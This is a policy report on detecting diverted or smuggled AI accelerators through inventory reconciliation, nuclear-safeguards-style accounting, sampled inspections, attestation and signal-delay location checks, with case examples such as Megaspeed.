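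In the example, suppose the other site's receiving log shows 1,056 modules, not 1,024. Four extra servers went on the truck, which accounts for 32 of the missing modules. The supplier's return file shows 14 repairs that nobody entered, and each accounts for one missing module and one unrecorded module. Six more pairs of serial numbers differ by a single character and have the same rack position, so the differences are probably typing errors.

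| | Missing | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 88 | 24 |
| Extra servers sent to the other site | −32 | – |
| Repairs not entered | −14 | −14 |
| Typing errors | −6 | −6 |
| Still unexplained | 36 | 4 |

At the resale price of an H100, the 36 modules would be worth about $930,000. The investigator should next find out when each module last responded to the site's management software. Poor repair records are a likely explanation if the modules stopped responding one by one over a year. If all 36 stopped on the same weekend, the investigator should find out who was in the building at the time.

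The serial numbers of the four unrecorded modules could also lead to the companies that first bought them, and perhaps to another site that is missing them.

### How many records are wrong anyway

Matching is useful only if honest sites have fairly accurate records. In the best-known study of inventory errors, *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. About 58% of the wrong records overstated the stock and the rest understated it, so many of the errors would have canceled out in a store's total.

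If 65% of the records in the example were wrong, there would be about 9,900 differences, and 36 stolen modules would be impossible to pick out. But there are good reasons to expect a much lower rate. A record in the study gave the quantity of one product in one store, so a single misplaced bottle of shampoo among 30 would make it wrong, while a serial-level record covers only one module. Shoppers also put goods back on the wrong shelf and sometimes steal them, and cashiers scan one flavor twice instead of scanning two. Data centers have locked doors and few visitors, and most of their accelerators report to a computer all day. A lost module costs tens of thousands of dollars, so operators have a reason to keep track of each one.

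Some parts of a data center are more like a shop, though. Stockrooms that track spares by model and quantity could have the same kinds of error as shop inventories, as could repair benches where technicians swap parts in a hurry. DeHoratius and Raman found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in errors, and differences between stores for 2.7%. If data centers are similar, an inspector should expect error rates to depend more on the kind of record than on the site, and calculate separate rates for installed modules, spares and repairs.

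Even a low error rate causes many false alarms. Suppose there are 50 sites of this size, and 36 modules have been stolen from one of them. If 0.5% of the records are wrong for innocent reasons, each site will have about 76 innocent differences, or 3,800 in all. Fewer than one in 100 differences would then involve a stolen module. At an error rate of 0.05%, there would be about 380 innocent differences, and roughly one in 12 differences would involve a stolen module. Better records are therefore worth funding before investigators. Regular counts also help, since DeHoratius and Raman list auditing among the practices that reduce errors.

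Each wrongly recorded serial number creates two false differences, because the correct number is missing and an incorrect one appears in its place. If staff scanned 15,180 labels and got 0.1% wrong, they would add about 30 false differences. Reading the serial numbers with software avoids these errors for every module that is switched on.

### How nuclear safeguards handle the same problem

Nuclear inspectors have compared accounting records with physical stocks for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers inventory changes, physical inventories and the material balance. Operators divide their plants into areas and keep a separate balance for each one.

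*Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, a model text that the IAEA wrote for an imaginary country called Neptune, sets out three reports:

- An **inventory change report** records material that enters or leaves an area, such as a shipment or a loss.
- A **physical inventory listing** shows what the operator found when it took stock.
- A **material balance report** starts with the previous inventory, adds the increases, subtracts the decreases and compares the result with the new inventory.

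The final difference is called *material unaccounted for*. Countries can attach a short note to any report to explain something unusual.

US nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards have similar duties. A federal rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Accounting reports*, requires operators to submit inventory change reports and a balance based on the material "actually present", and lets them correct the reports later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instructions in Shoemaker's *DOE/NRC Form 742C, Physical Inventory Listing* cover material that a company has received, produced, possessed, transferred, consumed, disposed of or lost. A separate entry for losses would also be useful in data center records.

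The meaning of a difference between records and inventory depends on the material. Plants that handle powders and liquids have to measure them in bulk, always with some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, while the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. A difference of 20 kilograms could be theft or measurement error, so inspectors need statistics, cameras and seals as well as the material balance.

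Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods rather than measure them, so any discrepancy in a power plant's expected 200 fuel assemblies needs a specific explanation. Accelerators can be counted too, so the target for unexplained modules should be zero. A site shouldn't be able to dismiss 36 missing modules as 0.2% measurement error.

This advantage disappears if the certificate for the 96 destroyed modules gives only a weight. The investigator must then rely on bulk measurement, with far worse instruments than a plutonium plant has.

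The most useful nuclear practice to copy is probably double reporting, in which the sender and receiver each report the same transfer. In the example, the data center would have reported sending 1,024 modules and the other site would have reported receiving 1,056. Someone could have found the mistake within weeks instead of waiting for the yearly count. Double reporting adds little cost if both companies already scan what they ship.

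*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares chip tracking with nuclear accounting. It describes a chip registry as feasible in the near term and trade data analysis as possible now. The comparison is limited because nuclear operators work under agreements that give inspectors a right to visit, while most data centers have made no such agreement.

### Lenders and tax offices

An operator that controls both its database and its building could make the database match the hardware inside. It has much less control over what it has already told its bank, the tax office and customs, and it may have told each of them something different.

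Lenders' lists can be detailed. The records that document the Shanghai rack also include other hardware. Stan reports that a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm.

Even these lists can leave the chip model unclear. One deal in the central bank records that Reuters examined covered 128 servers with 1,024 chips and total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is close to the 989 trillion rating shared by NVIDIA's H100 and the H800, a version that NVIDIA was allowed to sell to China until late 2023, so the chips could be either. As The Korea Times notes, the records don't establish that the servers contained banned chips or how they entered the country. Serial numbers would probably settle both points.

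Supporting equipment can provide another estimate of the number of GPUs at a site. The same records list more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 network cards at the Shanghai site. Many AI servers have about one such card per GPU, which would suggest roughly 10,000 GPUs. The 512 servers in the leasing deals would hold only 4,096 GPUs at eight each, and one of those deals did not list the Shanghai site. The extra cards could be spares or belong to storage servers, so the difference is a reason to investigate further but does not establish the number of GPUs.

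Many US states tax business equipment, and companies file a yearly return with its cost, location and year of purchase. A company wouldn't normally pay tax on servers it had already sold, so a sudden fall in the declared value could reveal a disposal that it hadn't reported elsewhere. Tax returns can also be compared with the equipment lists that companies give their banks. Companies have a motive to overstate their equipment when borrowing and understate it when paying tax, so the comparison is most informative when the two records disagree, such as when a company lists 2,000 servers for its bank and 1,500 for the tax office. But returns often group equipment by year and type, and state or local governments may exempt data centers from the tax to attract them.

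Sales taxes also leave records. Chinese tax invoices showed that the company Sharetronic had sold 276 Super Micro servers of a specific model and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices didn't specify the chips, but the United States restricted every chip the servers could have contained. The model name was therefore enough to reveal a problem, but not to identify the original buyer.

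### Customs records from both ends

When a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia, Taiwan records an export and Malaysia records an import. An investigator can compare the two records for quantity, weight, value and date. Small differences are normal because import values often include freight and insurance while export values don't, and a shipment that leaves on June 29 may arrive in July. A shipment that Taiwan recorded and Malaysia didn't warrants more scrutiny, although it may have passed through a free-trade zone that Malaysia leaves out of its import figures.

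A perfect match shows only that the goods arrived. To check whether they left again, the investigator needs Malaysia's export records and the import records of places such as Hong Kong. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to check this for Megaspeed's local subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

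Private companies also sell customs data that names importers and their suppliers, which can reveal sales that a seller won't confirm. TechSpot reports that records from one such company, ImportGenius, show a Gigabyte unit supplying Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

Megaspeed is also the best real example of the balance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs up to November 2025, while NVIDIA cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

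Here too, the totals may obscure a mismatch between GPU models. According to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, more than half of the imports were from the Blackwell line, but NVIDIA's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs at the data centers. If "more than half" refers to units, at least 68,000 Blackwells arrived and more than 60,000 of them were not at the sites, which exceeds the entire gap between the import and site totals. The sites would then have held over 10,000 more older GPUs than the import records can explain. Perhaps the share refers to value instead, or the older GPUs came from a supplier or country that the records don't cover. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without serial numbers.

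There are also innocent explanations for the gap. One batch of Blackwells had arrived only a month before the report, though most had been in the region for more than six months. An NVIDIA official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. A dated list of each warehouse's contents would be much better evidence than that statement.

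Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead its inventory audit, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. To find any missing GPUs, the lawyers need to start with the suppliers' serial numbers and account for each one. If they start with the GPUs that are in the buildings now, their list won't show which ones are missing.

### Power use

Power is a cruder test, but it's hard to fake on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at one Malaysian site until the landlord ended its contract. That would power about 480 GB300 racks, which hold roughly 35,000 GPUs, or about 54,000 H100s if each eight-GPU server draws 10.2 kilowatts. The site couldn't have powered all 136,000 GPUs, so an investigator would have to add up the power at every Megaspeed site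 before concluding anything.

Actual power consumption is more informative than contracted capacity, because a company can reserve power that it never uses. The best source is the utility or landlord, who sends the bill and has no obvious reason to understate it. Satellite images can help with undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and says that images can reveal major differences between what a country declares and what it has built.

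Measuring a site's power use can't detect small losses. The example site would use about 19 megawatts if its modules were H100s. The 36 unexplained modules would account for about 25 kilowatts of that, or 0.13%, and consumption changes by more than this whenever a training job pauses. An operator could also keep its power use high by running the remaining servers harder. The test works best against a company that has installed few of the servers it claims to run.

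### Accelerators that nobody sold

Some of the largest users of accelerators design their own for their data centers, including Google (with its TPUs), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. When one of these companies installs its own chips, there may be no customer, sales invoice or end-use statement, so a reconciliation that starts from sales records could miss those chips.

The book inventory then has to start with production. The foundry knows how many wafers it made, but a wafer is closer to bulk material than to a countable item, because some of the chips on it don't work. Suppose a foundry delivers 1,000 wafers with 60 chips each. If 75% to 85% of the chips work, the wafers hold 45,000 to 51,000 working chips, so a difference of a few thousand wouldn't prove that any were missing. The count becomes exact only when the packager tests each finished chip and gives it an identifier. The packager's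 test log is therefore the natural opening list, followed by the records of the manufacturer that puts the chips on boards and into servers.

The factories that make the chips usually belong to a different company from the one that sells the accelerators, so their records give the investigator some outside evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counted fewer than two dozen factories making the most advanced types of chip in 2023, so there are few to ask. Memory suppliers' records offer another check. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of memory and the company bought 400,000 stacks, it can't have made more than 50,000 accelerators.

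After that, the chips stay inside one company, and most of the records are its own transfer orders and asset entries. When the company moves chips between countries, such as from Taiwan to its own data center in Malaysia, it also has to declare them to customs and state their value, even though there is no sale. Those declarations may be the only records of the move held outside the company, and they are unlikely to list serial numbers.

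## How many accelerators must an inspector check, and how?

A company could show an inspector a packager's test log, a customs declaration and an asset register that agree on every serial number, even if it sold 100 of the accelerators the month before. The records will match as long as nobody updates the register after the sale. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards calls the equivalent trick "diversion into D", named after a statistic for the gap between an operator's figures and an inspector's measurements. The diverter removes material without changing the accounts, and according to the glossary, an inspector can detect this only by measuring the containers. With accelerators, someone has to visit the building or query the hardware, and compare the result with the register.

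At one minute per module, checking 10,000 modules takes about four working weeks, so most inspectors will have to settle for a sample.

### The chance of finding a missing unit

Suppose a register lists *N* modules, *d* of them are missing, and an inspector checks *n* modules chosen at random. The inspector finds nothing wrong only if all *d* missing modules are among the *N* − *n* that nobody checks. For one missing module, the chance of that is (*N* − *n*)/*N*. For the next, given that the first went unchecked, it is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of finding nothing is the product of all *d* fractions:

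(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

This is exact but hard to solve for *n*. The fractions are nearly equal, though, so replacing each one with the middle value, 1 − *n*/(*N* − (*d* − 1)/2), changes the result very little. If *P* is the desired chance of detection, the product should equal 1 − *P*. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = (1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*d*)) × (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2)

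The US Agriculture Department's animal health service, APHIS, uses a version of this formula to decide how many premises to test for a disease, as its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* explains.

If 100 of 10,000 modules are missing, an inspector needs 294 checks for a 95% chance of detection. The calculation is (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) × 9,950.5, which gives about 293.7 before rounding up.

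| Missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The approximation is very accurate. The exact tables that Wendelberger calculated for Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* also give 59 checks for 10,000 items with 5% defective. The IAEA uses an even simpler formula, which replaces the last bracket with *N* and gives 60, 296 and 2,589 checks for the first three rows. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula never requires more than three unnecessary checks in the cases that matter for safeguards.

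A clean sample means that if 100 modules had been missing, the inspector would probably have found at least one. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that nothing is missing. Ten modules could still be missing, since 294 checks would find at least one of them only about 26% of the time.

The number of checks needed depends less on the size of the site than on the share of accelerators missing. Wendelberger's sample size for 5% defective is 59 for any stock from 4,234 to 10 million items. But at a site with 400,000 accelerators, 5% is 20,000. If only 100 were missing, an inspector would need about 11,800 checks to find one of them.

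The inspector first has to decide how large a loss to look for. The IAEA starts with the amount of material that would matter for a weapon and works out how many items someone would have to tamper with to divert that much. Nobody has set an equivalent amount for accelerators. One candidate is the threshold in the November rule on remote access, about 750 H100s. Looking for a loss that large at a site with 10,000 H100s would take only 39 checks. That threshold seems too lenient, because a loss of 700 H100s would fall below it, and those would sell for about $18 million.

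The IAEA also accepts lower chances of detection, and its common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. If 100 modules are missing, 23 checks give a 20% chance of detecting the loss, and an officer could do them in a morning. Five such visits would have a 67% chance of detecting the loss if it lasted throughout, and the operator couldn't predict which visit would detect it.

Honest record-keeping mistakes can also cause mismatches. If 0.5% of the site's records contain such mistakes, a sample of 294 has a 78% chance of including at least one. At 0.05%, the chance is about 14%. An inspector who finds a single mismatch should therefore draw a second sample and check the repair files.

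### When whole servers disappear

The formula assumes that the inspector picks modules one at a time from the whole list. In practice, an inspector who opens a server will read all eight modules in it, so the chance of detection depends on how the missing modules are spread across servers.

Suppose 104 modules are missing from a site with 1,250 servers that should hold eight modules each. If a thief took one module from each of 104 servers, the inspector needs to open only 35 servers for a 95% chance of finding a gap. If the thief took 13 whole servers, checking 35 servers gives only a 31% chance, even though they should hold 280 modules in total. The inspector would have to check 257 servers to reach 95%.

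The inspector can cover both possibilities by visiting 257 randomly chosen servers to confirm that each is present and working, then opening 35 of them, also chosen at random. If a visit takes two minutes and opening a server takes 15, the job takes about 17 hours. The IAEA uses a similar two-stage plan for items in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets.

### When a check can be fooled

An operator can replace a missing module with a replica or an older module, and the inspector may not notice. The calculations so far assume that the inspector always notices. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of recognizing it, and APHIS's formula also has a term for the chance of recognition. If an inspector recognizes a replica half the time, finding one of 100 replicas takes 589 checks instead of 294.

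*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which models a search for nuclear warheads in space, reaches the same conclusion in general form. When the sample is a small part of the total, only the share sampled multiplied by the chance of recognition matters, so checking 300 modules perfectly is about as good as checking 600 with a method that works half the time.

A larger sample can only partly make up for a weak check. If ten modules are replicas and a check recognizes one in five, checking all 10,000 modules would find at least one replica only 89% of the time. That figure assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, but replicas from one workshop probably have the same flaws. If one of them passes a label reader, the rest probably will too. In that case a bigger sample won't help, and the inspector needs a different kind of check.

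### Choosing the sample

An operator that learns in advance which 294 modules the inspector will check can pass the inspection with only those 294 in place. The operator should hand over its final list before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't later remove entries it doesn't want checked. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) studies a similar problem with private data, in which the owner commits to a set of items before a random selection that no single party controls.

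The paper counts an item as bad if its owner can't produce it, and inspectors should do the same. If the operator says a module in the sample is away for repair, inspectors should count it as missing until the supplier confirms having it, and they shouldn't let the operator offer another module instead.

### Shavit's proposal for sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the best-known plan for inspecting AI chips at random. The plan was designed to help governments verify an agreement that limits large AI training runs, rather than to check inventory records. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would sample chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They could do this at the data center, or the owner could send the chips to a neutral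 site.

The sampling works much like a search for missing modules. The chance that one sampled chip provides evidence is the share of the owner's chips used in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that a chip saved a fingerprint during that run. Shavit assumed that each H100 saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 95% would save at least one in 30 days. Shavit aimed for a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end.

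Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a training run of about 10^25 operations. Finishing in 30 days would take at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. Inspectors would have to sample roughly 63 chips a month, and Shavit's table gives 771 a year. The yearly sample rises to 24,300 chips for a run the size of GPT-3, which used about a thirtieth as much computation, and falls to 60 for a run 13 times larger than the first.

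Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year to catch runs of 10^25 operations. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021.

These numbers are encouraging, but the fingerprinting firmware would have to exist and run on the chips, and inspectors would need a complete list of the chips' owners. They would also need a way to prove that a company's training records match a saved fingerprint, which Shavit left as an open problem. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the limit. A forbidden training run uses thousands of chips, whereas an export inspector may be looking for a few dozen.

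Later proposals rely less on sampling chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to the largest clusters and checking random chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras, information from suppliers, and inspections to find undeclared clusters, which a sample drawn from a list of declared clusters would miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and calls for continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters.

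*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording data at the network cables instead of on the chips. Network taps would compute a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. But because the method monitors a cluster's activity, it wouldn't reveal that someone had removed a server that was switched off.

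### Four ways to check an accelerator

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an on-site inspection could work. The company sends its inventory, rack map and the names of its representatives in advance. On arrival, inspectors confirm the representatives' identities, then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. The advice responds to the alleged deception in the Super Micro case.

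Inspectors have four main ways to check a unit. The ratings in this table are judgments.

| Check | Dummy servers | Copied labels | Units borrowed from another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled if someone changes the labels |
| Open the server | Catches empty cases, but perhaps not good replicas | Fooled, unless the label shows tampering | Fooled if someone changes the labels |
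| Query the device key | Catches them | Catches them, with a list pairing keys and serial numbers | Catches them, with the same list |
| Run a test workload | Catches them | Fooled | Fooled |

Querying the device key (attestation) is clearly the strongest check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then confirming the result with attestation, because attestation takes more time and resources. At a large site, the reverse order may be better. Software can query every working GPU, so inspectors don't need to sample them and can spend their time on the units that don't respond.

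At a site with 10,000 modules, about 383 might be out of action on an ordinary day. If the other 9,617 respond correctly, any missing modules must be among those 383, and finding one of ten missing modules would take 98 physical checks instead of 2,588. Inspectors could test boxed spares by plugging them into a working server, but dead modules would still need a label check and a repair file.

Los Alamos divides its work similarly. Staff check almost every item to confirm that it is present and that any seal is intact, but they measure only a random sample of the unsealed items.

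A test workload is a program that only the right hardware should be able to run at the expected speed. The acceptance tests that data centers run on new servers would expose an empty case, and more careful tests can also identify the model. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how quickly different parts of rented GPUs could reach their memory. The B200's 148 processing units split into two groups of 74, the H200's 132 split into two groups of 66, and the older V100 showed no split. Faking these patterns would be much harder for an operator than editing a model name in software.

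Small manufacturing differences may even distinguish two GPUs of the same model. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made the processing units in each of 24 H200s race to update a shared counter and recorded the order in which they succeeded. One run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But picking the right GPU out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of 10,000. Tee and Happel also didn't test whether the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts or changes in temperature.

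Inspectors could also use more drastic methods, such as cutting open a few chips to check whether they are genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose top level combines destructive tests with short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring, but according to the framework, that level isn't feasible yet.

### Checking without a visit

Inspecting by video is cheaper than traveling to the site but easier to fool. Dummy servers can look real on camera, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could generate a false live feed of a data center. They recommend that auditors give unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. For fixed cameras, they suggest putting a cryptographic certificate in each camera and placing each one in view of another. A live video of a running server doesn't establish which GPUs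 are inside, so the auditor should combine it with attestation.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would name a chip by serial number, and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would check it and send it back. This check is hard to fool if the staff can recognize a replica. It would also work for dead and boxed units, which can't run attestation.

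Return requests may be a larger burden than their proponents suggest. The proponents argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the normal work of replacing GPUs, and cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 modules replaces 45 a year. Ten requests would be a small addition, but if 100 modules were missing, they would have only a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take 294 requests, over six times the normal number of annual replacements. Removing one GPU from a GB300 tray would also mean removing at least the other GPU on the same superchip. Return requests therefore seem best for suspicious units and for modest, repeated checks across many sites.

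The deadline isn't perfect either. A smuggler who still controlled a chip might get it back in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Recovering a chip that had already been sold would be much harder.

### Borrowed accelerators

Suppose an operator lists 5,000 modules at each of two sites in Malaysia but has only 9,800 in total. An inspector visits the first site on Monday and counts 5,000. On Tuesday night, staff truck 25 servers containing a total of 200 modules to the second site. On Thursday, the inspector counts 5,000 there too. A test workload would run normally at both sites, so it would not reveal the shortage.

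Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, and the IAEA counters it with simultaneous inspections, in which teams visit two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. The gap between visits has to be shorter than the time needed to remove, transport and reinstall the equipment. Moving 25 servers could take less than a day, so both visits should take place on the same morning.

Device keys reduce the need for inspectors in both buildings. If someone recorded which keys went to which site at delivery, the 200 borrowed modules would respond with keys listed for the other site. Without such a list, the inspector can query both sites within the same few minutes and look for keys that appear twice or a total that is too low. Checking boxed spares still requires people in both buildings.

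The IAEA also uses short-notice random inspections at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator regularly submits up-to-date declarations of its activities without knowing when an inspector will come, so it can't adjust its figures for the visit. A data center could likewise submit its module list every night.

Neither method prevents a data center from borrowing a GPU over a network. For example, a computer in Malaysia could relay the inspector's query to a GPU in Shenzhen. To detect this, the inspector has to measure how long the answer takes.

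### Location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fiber signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200,000 kilometers per second. If a server at a known place sends a message and gets a reply, the signal has covered the distance twice. The distance to the device is therefore at most:

½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 100 kilometers. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a challenge to module 107 and gets a signed reply after 3 milliseconds, the module must be within 300 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Relaying the messages through a computer in Malaysia wouldn't shorten that time.

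The same reply wouldn't prove that the module was in Malaysia, because part of Indonesia is also within 300 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur. Using several such servers, called landmarks, can narrow the module's location to the area where their circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

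An operator can add delay but can't reduce it below the physical minimum, so a fast reply proves that a device is near, while a slow one proves very little. The rule should therefore require a fast reply to a landmark near the declared site. The inspector should also allow for signals sent through air or hollow fiber, which travel at close to the full speed of light and raise the distance limit to 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time.

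Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented GPUs with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. For a B200, 169 devices got replies. One reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its registered location was wrong, so they discarded it. Measurements from the other 168 placed the GPU within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the GPU was at most 79 kilometers from that device. The method placed a V100, which had fewer measuring devices nearby, within 270 kilometers of its declared site.

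An earlier test, which measured delays from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 distant landmarks, was much less precise. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometers, and the delays alone couldn't rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy depends heavily on having a landmark close to the site.

These tests located a computer on the network, but the GPU could have been somewhere else. The paper argues that a record of each GPU's memory timing, stored with the network measurements, links the GPU to that computer. This isn't fully convincing, because measuring the timing pattern takes seconds, long enough to query a GPU on another continent. A strong check requires the GPU itself to sign the timed reply quickly, because each extra millisecond it spends computing adds 100 kilometers to its possible distance.

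Satellite navigation could be used to check an accelerator's location, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that GPS signals are vulnerable to spoofing. Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals and may offer better protection.

### NVIDIA's fleet software

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that location tracking based on signal delay would take two to four years to develop. A basic version took less time. By December 2025, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that estimates a GPU's location from the signal delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An NVIDIA official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based services.

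NVIDIA announced the product that month as an optional tool for monitoring GPU health. It is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence, and some foreign cloud companies have to use it. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each server sends data to a cloud service, which shows the customer an inventory, health alerts and attestation results. But in its descriptions, NVIDIA doesn't promise a strict distance limit like the one calculated for module 107, and the operator controls the server where the program runs.

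Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a dedicated system would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Even the top of that range is about the price of two GB300 racks.

### Objections to location checks

Some critics fear that a location feature could let outsiders disable or spy on a customer's GPUs. In a report carried by Vietnam Star, NVIDIA told CNBC that its software can't let outsiders disable GPUs and that "there is no kill switch". Customers can partly check this because parts of the software are open source. A signed reply also needn't reveal anything about what a GPU is computing. The concern is still reasonable, because attackers could target any program with an outside connection, and a central list of where valuable hardware is located would interest thieves.

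A smaller problem is that a busy network can delay a reply and make a GPU seem farther away than it is. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply removes most of this error. If a GPU still fails, the sensible response is a video check or a visit, and the GPU can stay on in the meantime. Data centers with no outside connection can't use this method and would need visits.

Key theft is harder to deal with. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access could extract a GPU's key with specialized laboratory equipment. A decoy in Malaysia could then answer on time while the real GPU ran in Shenzhen. They propose using hardware fingerprints instead of keys, but their test takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator that found a way to run it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 kilometers. For now, fingerprints look more useful as a separate identity check.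 Key theft would still be slow and expensive for a smuggler with thousands of GPUs, because each key would have to be extracted separately.

The most serious limitation of a location check is that a GPU has to be installed and connected before it can reply. In most of the known smuggling cases, the accelerators disappeared before that point. A missing reply is still useful if the seller sets a deadline. If a module sold to a Malaysian data center hasn't responded from the declared site within, say, 60 days of delivery, an inspector should visit and ask to see it. If the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro warehouse were dummies, they would have failed that test, however convincing their labels were.

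## Who should keep a register of accelerators, and at what cost?

An inspector can follow up on a module that hasn't replied within 60 days only if somebody has a list of the modules due to reply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no such list. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald identified this as a primary problem for the chip controls and proposed a register. Later proposals differ mainly in who would keep the register.

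| Who keeps the list | Who reports, and when | Who can see it | Diversion it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator | The operator, when an official asks | The operator, and officials on request | Missing modules at the sites officials choose to check |
| The seller | Buyers after delivery, then software at intervals | The seller, and officials if it reports a problem | New hardware that never starts up at the declared site |
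| A national government | The old owner, after each sale or move | That government | Buyers with more hardware than they can house, and modules that turn up with an owner who never reported getting them |
| An international body | Governments and chip makers, on a schedule set by treaty | The body's inspectors | Modules that one country exported to a second and a third now declares |

### Lists kept by operators or sellers

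Leaving the records with operators is the cheapest design and the closest to current US law. An official who suspects a data center asks for its list and compares it with the seller's. But the operator can edit the list before handing it over, so the design works better for companies with a reputation to lose than for shell companies.

Sellers know what they shipped, and some can contact the hardware afterward. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its AI chips across its data centers to protect against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). In their 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist propose similar tracking for exported chips. Designers such as NVIDIA would ask buyers to verify each chip's location within a month of shipment. The designers would also keep a running list of chips and buyers and tell BIS whenever a notable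 batch went missing.

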